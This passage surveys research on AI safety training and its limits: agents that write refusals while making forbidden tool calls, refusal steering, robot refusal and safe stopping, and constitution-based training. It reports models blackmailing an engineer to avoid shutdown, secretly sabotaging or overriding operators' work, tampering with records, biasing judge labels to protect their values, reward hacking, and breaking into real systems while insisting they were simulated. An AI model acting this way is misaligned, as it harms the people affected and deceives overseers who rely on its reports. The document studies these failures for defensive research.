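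The thinking mode of OpenAI's Images 2.0, which reasons before drawing, learned to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Before filtering, it produced forbidden pictures 6.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. But the filters caught only 87.5% of the thinking mode's forbidden pictures, compared with 96.1% of the standard mode's, so the share of unsafe pictures that got through was almost the same, at 0.8% and 0.9%. The training seems to have mainly prevented pictures that the filters would have caught anyway, though users still benefit because they get a safe picture instead of an error.

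For a hosted service, the output check is therefore the layer to build first, because it is the only layer that examines the finished picture. The service still pays to generate the pictures that this check blocks, so it helps to check prompts before generation too, especially for video. A developer who releases a generator's weights can't rely on either check, because anyone running the model can leave them out. The released weights do include the effects of preference training, but the preference pairs need to cover the harms the developer most wants to prevent.

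## Refusing in words and refusing in action: tool calls and robots

An agent's refusal in words doesn't cancel its tool calls. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks in a test set called BrowserART when asked directly as a chatbot, and 74% as a browser agent.

An agent may refuse a request in chat but carry out the same request once it has tools. It may also write a refusal and make the forbidden tool call in the same exchange, which would mislead anyone who monitors the agent by reading its replies.

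### Refusing and acting in the same exchange

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models for refusals accompanied by forbidden tool calls: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. Each model worked as an assistant in a regulated field, such as finance or pharmaceuticals, with mock tools that returned invented personal data. Of the 17,420 runs, 3,887 used legitimate requests. Fixed rules in code determined whether the model had attempted a forbidden call. A run counted as a gap if the model attempted a forbidden call but, in its final reply, refused the request and revealed no personal data.

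All six models sometimes refused in writing while making a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 harmful runs even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's.

In some of GPT-5.2's runs, the reply showed "[REDACTED]" in place of social security numbers, dates of birth or login credentials, while the tool calls contained the real values. Someone reading the reply would think the model had protected the data, even though it had already tried to send it elsewhere. By a rough keyword count, nearly half of GPT-5.2's unsafe runs combined a refusal or disclaimer with a forbidden tool call.

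Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mostly affected the words because raters judged written answers. The redacted replies fit this idea well. Many of the other cases have a milder explanation. The final reply, which was used for scoring, was written after the tool calls finished, so a model could have fetched a record, seen what was in it and then declined to pass it on. The two processes can't be fully separate, because the cautious system prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2 runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, and the other five models improved too.

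Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Under a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful runs, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each model's rate of avoiding forbidden calls was only 11% to 24%.

### Refusing in chat, then acting with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, a version for a model with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure from the user. Half the sets are harmful, so each of the five open models was tested on 384 harmful sets.

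Each field has five tools, and each tool has one rule defining an unsafe call, for 20 rules in all. A call breaks a rule if, for example, it asks for protected health information or leaves a required approval field empty. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so they rarely flag ordinary tool use.

The main measure is conditioned divergence:

$$\Delta_m=\frac{\bigl|\{t\in\mathcal{T}_R:\ \text{unsafe}_m(t)\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal{T}_R|}$$

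- 𝒯_R is the set of triples whose chat version the model refused.
- m is the tool setting, either ordinary or with added pressure.
- unsafe_m(t) is true if the model made an unsafe call on triple t in that setting.

Because the measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat, a model can't get a high score simply by refusing very little.

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful chat requests (75.3%). When it had tools and the ordinary wording, it made unsafe calls on 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 0.519. It also made unsafe calls on 59 of the 95 requests it hadn't refused in chat, bringing the total to 209 of 384. Qwen was therefore only slightly less likely to make an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat (52%) than on those it hadn't (62%).

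The same arithmetic gives the last column for the other models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

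In every model, requests refused in chat led to fewer unsafe calls than other requests did, so chat refusals partly predict actions, but they are a poor basis for comparing models. Llama and Qwen refused about equally often in chat, yet Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Command R had the lowest divergence mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

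Added pressure raised the divergence for Qwen (to 65.7%) and Mistral, but not for the other three models. Replacing a neutral system prompt with one that included safety reminders lowered it from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 3% for Gemma.

The tool versions are also worded differently from the chat versions because they mention specific tools, and this could account for some of the divergence. Cartagena and Teixeira checked for a similar effect by comparing prompts that named a tool with prompts that only described a goal, and found a significant difference only for GPT-5.2.

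Gupta and colleagues also found turns in which a model both refused in words and made a forbidden tool call. In one run, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not execute it. According to the log, it made the call with the option to include privileged material switched on.

### What restoring the refusal signal fixed

To find out why refusals fail to carry over to tool calls, Gupta and colleagues located a refusal direction in each model by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless chat requests. They then measured the signal along that direction just before the model began to respond. The signal was weaker with tools than without them in every model except Llama. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five models. When a prompt that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that didn't, the prompt that led to the unsafe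 call had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

If the weak signal causes the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The team ran 300 harmful tool prompts through each model and set the signal to the strength it had on the matching chat prompt.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Model made no call | Model made a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
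| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |

Restoring the signal mostly affected whether the model made a call at all. When a model still made a call, the call was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The apparent exception, Gemma, is based on about 40 unsafe calls, and nearly all of its improvement came from making no call.

The experiment may not have identified the right refusal direction, so it doesn't show that refusal and tool use are mostly unrelated. Removing the direction lowered chat refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but raised them in Gemma and Qwen (from 78% to 94% in Qwen). Refusal may also depend on several directions, in which case restoring one would have only a partial effect. Llama's figures deserve the least weight because it made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful prompts in the main test but on 61% in this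 one before the direction was restored.

Strengthening the signal instead of restoring it can make a model less useful to ordinary users. The strongest setting that still gave coherent output cut Qwen's unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful prompts, but its tool use on harmless prompts also fell, from 66% to 48%. A mild setting worked better for Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls without making the model much less useful.

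### Refusal training in text can reach tool calls

A more direct test is to train a model to refuse in text only and see whether its tool calls change. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, ran this test on seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched web pages. Test requests gave the model a web address and asked it to use the page for something harmful, while control requests asked for a summary of the same page.

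Before the training, the models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summaries but only 8% to 90% of the harmful requests, so harmfulness already affected whether they called the tool. The requested action mattered more than the topic. Replacing the action with a neutral one, such as "describe", raised the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8.

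The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. None of these examples involved a tool.

| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before | Calls on harmful requests, after | Calls on harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
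| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the top three models, harmful calls fell by 61.5, 54.8 and 19.6 points, and the models still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests. This is evidence that the behaviour transferred from text to action. The other four results are less useful because Llama 3.2 became reluctant to use the tool for harmless requests too, Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using it altogether, and Qwen2.5 began to produce repeated tool-call tokens.

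These failures may reflect the training recipe more than the models, because the researchers used the same settings for all seven and trained each only once. They also didn't do a comparison run with only the 80 ordinary requests, so some of the drop in the successful models could come from fine-tuning in general.

Before this training, the seven models together wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their harmful calls. The share was 46.6% for Mistral Nemo and 44.0% for Hermes, the two models in which text training later worked best, but only 11.5% for Llama 3.1. With three models this could be chance, but it suggests that text training can work even when a model's words and calls don't match.

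Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so Nawal and colleagues also scored the answers. On average across the models, 74.5% of the answers that followed a harmful call were harmful. Mistral 7B rarely fetched the page, but it still gave harmful answers from its own knowledge to 59.5% of the requests. A test of a tool-using model therefore has to score both the calls and the replies, including replies that come without a call.

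### Refusals that come only at the start of a task

All these requests were harmful from the outset. On longer tasks, the request can be ordinary and the danger can appear partway through, for example when a document the user wants forwarded turns out to contain confidential credentials. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, built OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 such tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran every task three times and counted it as unsafe if any run ended in harm. Claude 4.5 Opus was unsafe on 48.0% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 73.0%. The open models that operated the computer on their own were unsafe on more than 90% and never refused.

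When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. Refusals after the fifth step were extremely rare. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models check for danger when they first see a task and seldom check again.

The timing alone doesn't prove this. If a model refuses at the start whenever it recognises a danger, the remaining tasks are those whose dangers it finds hard to recognise, so later refusals would be rare even if it kept checking. But other evidence supports the conclusion. Opus sometimes recognised a problem and carried on. It identified a website as a gambling site and then wrote a strategy guide for it, and in another task it read an abusive message and forwarded it. A separate guard that checked other agents at every step also triggered many refusals at the second and third steps.

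Some failures happen simply because the agent never looks at the dangerous content, and better refusal training won't help with these. In the coding tasks, both Claude models followed the project's instructions to run setup scripts and didn't open the scripts first.

Splitting tasks between models made refusals even rarer. In CoAct-1, one model plans the task and a second operates the screen, one subtask at a time. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both roles, the share of unsafe tasks rose from 73.0% to between 88% and 93%, depending on the type of harm. The second model receives instructions such as "type the username" without the task's purpose.

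Ding and colleagues tested this explanation on 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out as CoAct-1's operator. Sonnet behaved unsafely on 27.9% of them when given the original instruction again, and on 79.1% when given the full list of subtasks instead. Asking Sonnet to work out the user's goal from the subtasks didn't help, and the instructions it reconstructed led to harm on 86.1% of the tasks.

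Using larger subtasks increased refusals somewhat. In a test on 80 tasks, GPT-5 as the planner refused 15 when it had to describe the whole job in one instruction and 5 when it could split the job into ten. Developers could also pass the user's original request to every model along with its subtask, though Ding and colleagues didn't test this.

### Safe and unsafe versions of the same movement

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations, and that no content filter can correct a harmful movement once the robot has made it. A model that outputs only movements can't refuse in words. It can refuse only by moving differently or staying still, unless a developer adds an outside check or written rules, such as a robot constitution.

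It is hard to tell whether a robot is refusing or failing. A robot that doesn't hand a knife to a baby may have recognised the danger, or it may lack the skill to pick up the knife. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with paired scenes that need the same movement. For example, the robot might have to place a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a stovetop in the unsafe one. If it completes the safe task but not the unsafe one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

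The test also records how far the robot gets. It counts an attempt when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, a commitment when the robot reaches a position from which the harm is about to happen, and a success on an unsafe task when the harm occurs. On a task involving a power outlet, the model NORA completed the unsafe version 34% of the time, compared with 36% for VLA-Adapter, but committed to it more often, 62% compared with 46%. NORA was clumsier, so a test that recorded only completed harm would have made it look safer.

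Chen and colleagues trained four models on demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at these tasks, they also got better at unsafe tasks they had never seen. The team then trained two of the models again with refusal demonstrations mixed in, in which the arm approaches the workspace and returns to its resting position without carrying out the task. They also tested one of these two models, π₀, on a physical robot arm, with a mannequin in place of a baby.

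| Model and training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulated, safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, simulated, with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π₀, simulated, safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π₀, simulated, with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| π₀, physical arm, safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% | – |
| π₀, physical arm, with refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% | – |

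Refusal training therefore works well for robot movements when the training examples are themselves movements, and it barely reduced these robots' performance on safe tasks. The refusal demonstrations used the same kinds of scene as the tests, so the results give little evidence about hazards that the training left out. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and unsafe scenes look almost the same, which suggests that the models had partly learned to recognise particular scenes.

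Chen and colleagues suspect that these models contain some knowledge of the hazards but don't use it when choosing movements. To support this, they showed the scenes and instructions to a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 32B, which flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the threats to property. That is weak evidence about the smaller models that control the robots. A better test would be to ask the language model inside each robot policy whether it would refuse the same instruction in words.

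### When stopping is dangerous

A robot may also need to stop a task it has already begun. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested this in simulation by letting an ordinary policy begin a prohibited task and then handing control to a policy trained not to do it. Some of the trained policies left a stove off when they were in control from the start, but turned it on in nearly every run when they took over early in the task, and in every run when they took over midway. These policies resemble the desktop agents that refuse at the first step or not at all.

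Under other policies, the robot stopped but dropped the bottle it was holding. A test that checked only whether the robot had finished the prohibited task would count this as a successful refusal.

Liu and colleagues' method, SAFI, teaches the robot what to do instead. They take demonstrations of the prohibited task and, at every moment in them, replace the correct movement with a holding command, in which the arm stays where it is and the gripper keeps doing what it was doing. The model trains on these and on permitted tasks together:

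$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prohibited}}\bigl[\ell(\hat a,a_{\text{hold}})\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{permitted}}\bigl[\ell(\hat a,a_{\text{demo}})\bigr]$$

Here â is the model's predicted movement, a_hold is the holding command, a_demo is the demonstrated movement, and ℓ is the average absolute difference between two movements. Because the holding commands cover the whole task, the model learns to stop partway through as well as at the start.

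| Policy that took over | Prohibited task completed | Drops and other physical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained away from the prohibited movements | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Trained to return to its resting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Training a policy away from the prohibited movements without teaching it an alternative prevented most completions but caused more incidents than leaving the policy unchanged. The trained policy also sent commands at the controller's limit in every run. Returning to the resting position, a response modelled on HazardArena's refusals, was much safer but still caused some incidents. With SAFI, the held object ended up an average of 3.1 centimetres from its position at the takeover, compared with 27.6 centimetres for the policy that returned to rest.

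The second half of the loss preserves the robot's other skills. With SAFI, the robot completed 96.9% and 93.1% of the permitted tasks in two task groups, close to the original policy's 99.2% and 94.2%. Without that half of the loss, it completed none of the permitted tasks.

There were no incidents partly because the team tested a scripted hold on each task before training and left out the tasks it didn't stop safely. The experiments therefore show that a robot can learn to hold still on command from any point in a task, but not that holding still is usually safe. Liu and colleagues say that if an object is unstable or the robot is already pressing against something, a safe stop may require controlled movement, such as putting the object down or backing away. SAFI doesn't yet teach those responses, and no one has tested it on a physical robot.

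## Training agents with chat data and written principles

An agent can do harm that nobody asked for. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a test in which a model handles a company's email. The emails show that an engineer is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer called off the shutdown.

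Refusal training offers little protection here, because nobody has made a harmful request. The model has to judge its own plans. Developers would like to teach this with conversations and written principles, which are easier to produce than realistic agent tasks, but this works only if the model applies what it learned from text when it acts.

### Why Claude 4's chat training left a gap

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of the blackmail in Claude 4, Anthropic's newest model family at the time of the test. They considered three explanations:

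- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had rewarded such behaviour by accident.
- Training for other abilities had generalised badly.
- Safety training hadn't covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs.

They now think the third explanation is largely right. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat with no tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents.

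In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behaviour to a character named Claude, and that the model could stop playing that character in a dramatic story.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misalignment fell during reinforcement learning in their experiments, even in a model without any of their repairs. But they ran that reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about training for coding or other abilities.

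### Reasons worked better than examples

The team measured how often a model chose the harmful option in three "honeypots", invented scenarios designed to tempt it. The harmful options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option in 22% of runs on average.

The obvious fix was to train on scenarios similar to the test. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, then fine-tuned on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate fell only to 15%.

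They then generated responses using extra system prompts, which they removed before training. The most effective prompt described a model that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, argues against rules it finds unjust and leaves the final decision to humans. The resulting responses also avoided the bait, but explained at greater length why taking it would be wrong. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

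In each conversation in the third dataset, a user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In a published example, a security architect at a power grid asks how far to loosen a rule that requires human approval for large defensive measures. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Harmful option taken |
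|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data therefore matched the largest set of agent dilemmas with about 1/28 as many tokens. The resulting model also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall on a broader automated assessment, where models trained on the dilemmas improved less. Similarly, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

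The advice data produced this result only after a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document where Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. The original constitutional method has a similar rewriting stage. Without the rewrite, the trained model still took the harmful option 19% of the time, hardly better than with no added data.

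### Documents, stories and unused tools

If a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its safety training doesn't cover, a developer can try to change what it falls back on. Kutasov and colleagues took models that had only been pretrained and trained them further on AI-written documents that discuss Claude's constitution, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. They also added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Some of the stories describe the AI's inner life, such as how it sets boundaries or handles criticism, and few resemble the blackmail test.

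After this training and a small amount of ordinary chat fine-tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, which are averages over three scenarios and come from training that started with a finished model. Adding data improved results up to about 350 million tokens, so this approach needs far more text than the advice dataset.

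Models learned the constitution better from documents than from chat data. When the team converted each set of documents into questions and answers with the same information, the models trained on the chat version recalled less and made up more. One possible reason is that models acquire most of their knowledge from documents and learn mainly from chat how to use it. Models still didn't absorb the constitution fully. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

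The team also tested a smaller change to reinforcement learning. Most of the harmlessness tasks contained a harmful request and little else. The team kept the requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Models trained with some of these altered tasks improved faster on the honeypots. The gain was small, and because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

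### Evidence for and against transfer

These results suggest that alignment learned in chat doesn't automatically carry over to agents, since Claude 4 had plenty of chat training and still blackmailed people. They also suggest that chat data can help, because training on a small set of conversations without tools or autonomous action fixed most of the problem.

The two findings are compatible if the chat format matters less than what the conversations cover. Ordinary harmlessness data mostly teaches a model how to respond when a user asks for something harmful. In the advice data, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or getting around oversight, and the agent faces the same choice in the honeypots.

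The advice data was also closer to the test than its format suggests. To generate it, the team first gave a model a summary of the behaviour they were worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. Nobody has reported a comparison with equally careful advice about unrelated moral questions, such as family disputes. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that training on advice can change a model's actions when the advice and the actions involve the same kind of conflict, but not how broadly the effect generalises.

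### What newer Claude models still do

By May 2026, Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Later studies of newer models give a better idea of how broadly the fix works.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in simulated jobs. In one job, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model sabotaged it secretly, but Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11. Both told the team. In another job, a company founder wants help hiding a payment to himself. Claude models tampered with the records in 0 to 8 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so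 in all 20.

These rates show that the newer Claude models still override the people they work for, usually in defence of something they treat as right. The rates aren't a valid ranking of the models, because the researchers developed the scenarios by testing them on particular ones.

This tendency is a problem for constitutional methods, which rely on AI judges to label other models' outputs. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an objection to mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. When the prompt said a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said a "yes" would be used this way instead, it was wrong only 3.3% of the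 time.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced the five Claude judges' mislabelling rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%, but several of them then often declined to give a label. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% under the original definition. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is unfair to Claude, since every transcript involved values that Claude models tend to defend. The study doesn't test whether training on principles caused the mislabelling. But a developer who uses a model with strong values as a judge should check whether its labels change depending on what it is told they will be used for.

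#### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The most serious evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real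 company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic describes the two problems as biased reasoning and recklessness. Neither much resembles the blackmail test, which presents the model with an obvious ethical choice. Mythos 5 reasoned that there was no choice to make. A model that has learned to reason well about dilemmas can still fail if it convinces itself that it isn't facing one.

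Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown how serious this was. In a later simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are probably too high, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

A training choice may be part of the explanation. Anthropic had built reinforcement learning tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.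 The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the missing tasks may not account for the whole difference.

### When later rewards favour breaking the rules

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but the rewards in that experiment also favoured harmlessness. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

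Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this harder case on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They taught it a constitution with five rules, first with documents and example answers, then with reinforcement learning using an AI judge. The rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Afterwards they rewarded the model for breaking one of the rules.

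One experiment rewarded models for helpful answers to harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The constitution-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and caught up with the original by 120. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on other prompts limited the rate to 65% at 120 steps. The increase was delayed about as long in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

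The constitution did change how the models justified harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models first argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this in 34% of its own. Mythos 5 insisted that it was in a simulation, which looks similar, although Anthropic found no single cause for that behavior.

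Reward hacking gave a similar result. Training on coding tasks with exploitable tests taught the constitution-trained models to cheat on new coding tasks, though they still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on simple writing tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that rewarding agents only for task completion made existing rule violations more common and produced new ones, even when tasks that rewarded a violation were a minority of the training data. It also reports that agents could learn safer behaviour that carried over to new tasks and adjusted when they received wider permissions.

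#### Do the reasons matter after all?

Khursheed and colleagues also compared three versions of their constitution. The first gave only rules, the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third justified them by American interests. The version made little difference. On the agentic misalignment test, models trained on the first two versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and those trained on the third did so about as often as the original.

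The two teams varied different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that reasons matter more than actions. Kutasov and colleagues varied how much ethical reasoning the example answers contained. Khursheed and colleagues asked for reasoning about the constitution in all three versions and varied only the justification for the rules. National interest is also an odd reason to avoid hurting people. The result is evidence that adding just any justification to a list of rules isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that good reasons are useless, and it comes from one fairly small model.

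### Training on the agent's own actions

The alternative to chat data is to train on what agents do. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one model acts and another simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky, such as asking the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without specifying the new dose.

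Plaut began with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters whose developers had already given them safety training. One of the two AI evaluators scored them between 1.4 and 1.7 out of 3 for safety, although Plaut had expected them to act safely. The models usually acted at the first opportunity, and one guessed the new dose. This is further evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't prepare models for agent work.

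Plaut then ran DPO on pairs of complete task records, preferring the safer one. After this training, the model that had guessed the dose asked the user for it. A second round of DPO preferred the more helpful record, whether or not it was safe. To measure how much of the first round survived, Plaut calculated

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

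where S is the safety score after each kind of training. If the scores were 2.34, 1.50 and 2.50 for the three kinds in the order they first appear, persistence would be 0.84/1.00, or 84%. These scores are invented, but 84% is the average that Plaut found, with a range from 64% to 105% across models and settings.

Across all the training runs, the more a model's safety improved, the more its helpfulness fell (R² = 0.77). Reversing the training order nearly erased the gains in helpfulness. Training on both goals at once also produced a compromise, even though the data included agents that gathered information first and scored well on both. This may be partly because there were fewer suitable training pairs for the combined goal.

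Plaut's result looks more hopeful than Khursheed and colleagues' because the second round of training worked against safety less. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in Plaut's data, so preferring helpful records didn't systematically favour unsafe ones, whereas Khursheed and colleagues rewarded rule-breaking directly. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much of the first round.

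### Constitutions for robots

Robots can use written principles without any further training. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, put a constitution in the prompt of a vision-language model and asked whether an instruction would violate it in the scene shown. The model acts as a check on the robot's instructions. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also automated the writing of the rules:

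1. They take a photograph of an ordinary home or office, and a model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. A model writes several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
4. A merging step goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if it is new and doesn't conflict with the others.
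5. An amending step invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats.

The team tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro on their ASIMOV benchmark, in which the model judges whether people would find an instruction undesirable. The benchmark uses pictures, scenarios based on hospital injury reports, and moral dilemmas. The team ran each test normally, then again after prompting the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

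| Constitution | Length in characters | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
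| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline 84.3% averages the normal and swapped tests, so it isn't comparable to the 83.6% that the model scored in the normal test without a constitution. In the normal test, the constitution with the best average score added about four points, and a much shorter one did slightly better. Long constitutions helped mainly when the model's own judgement was compromised, because a specific rule such as staying inside a fence needs little moral interpretation. The comparison in the swapped test is unfair because the model without a constitution had no fixed standard to follow.

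Amending rules didn't always help either, as with the Three Laws. Very long constitutions are also slow to process and hard for people to review, so the 32-rule version is more practical than the best-performing one.

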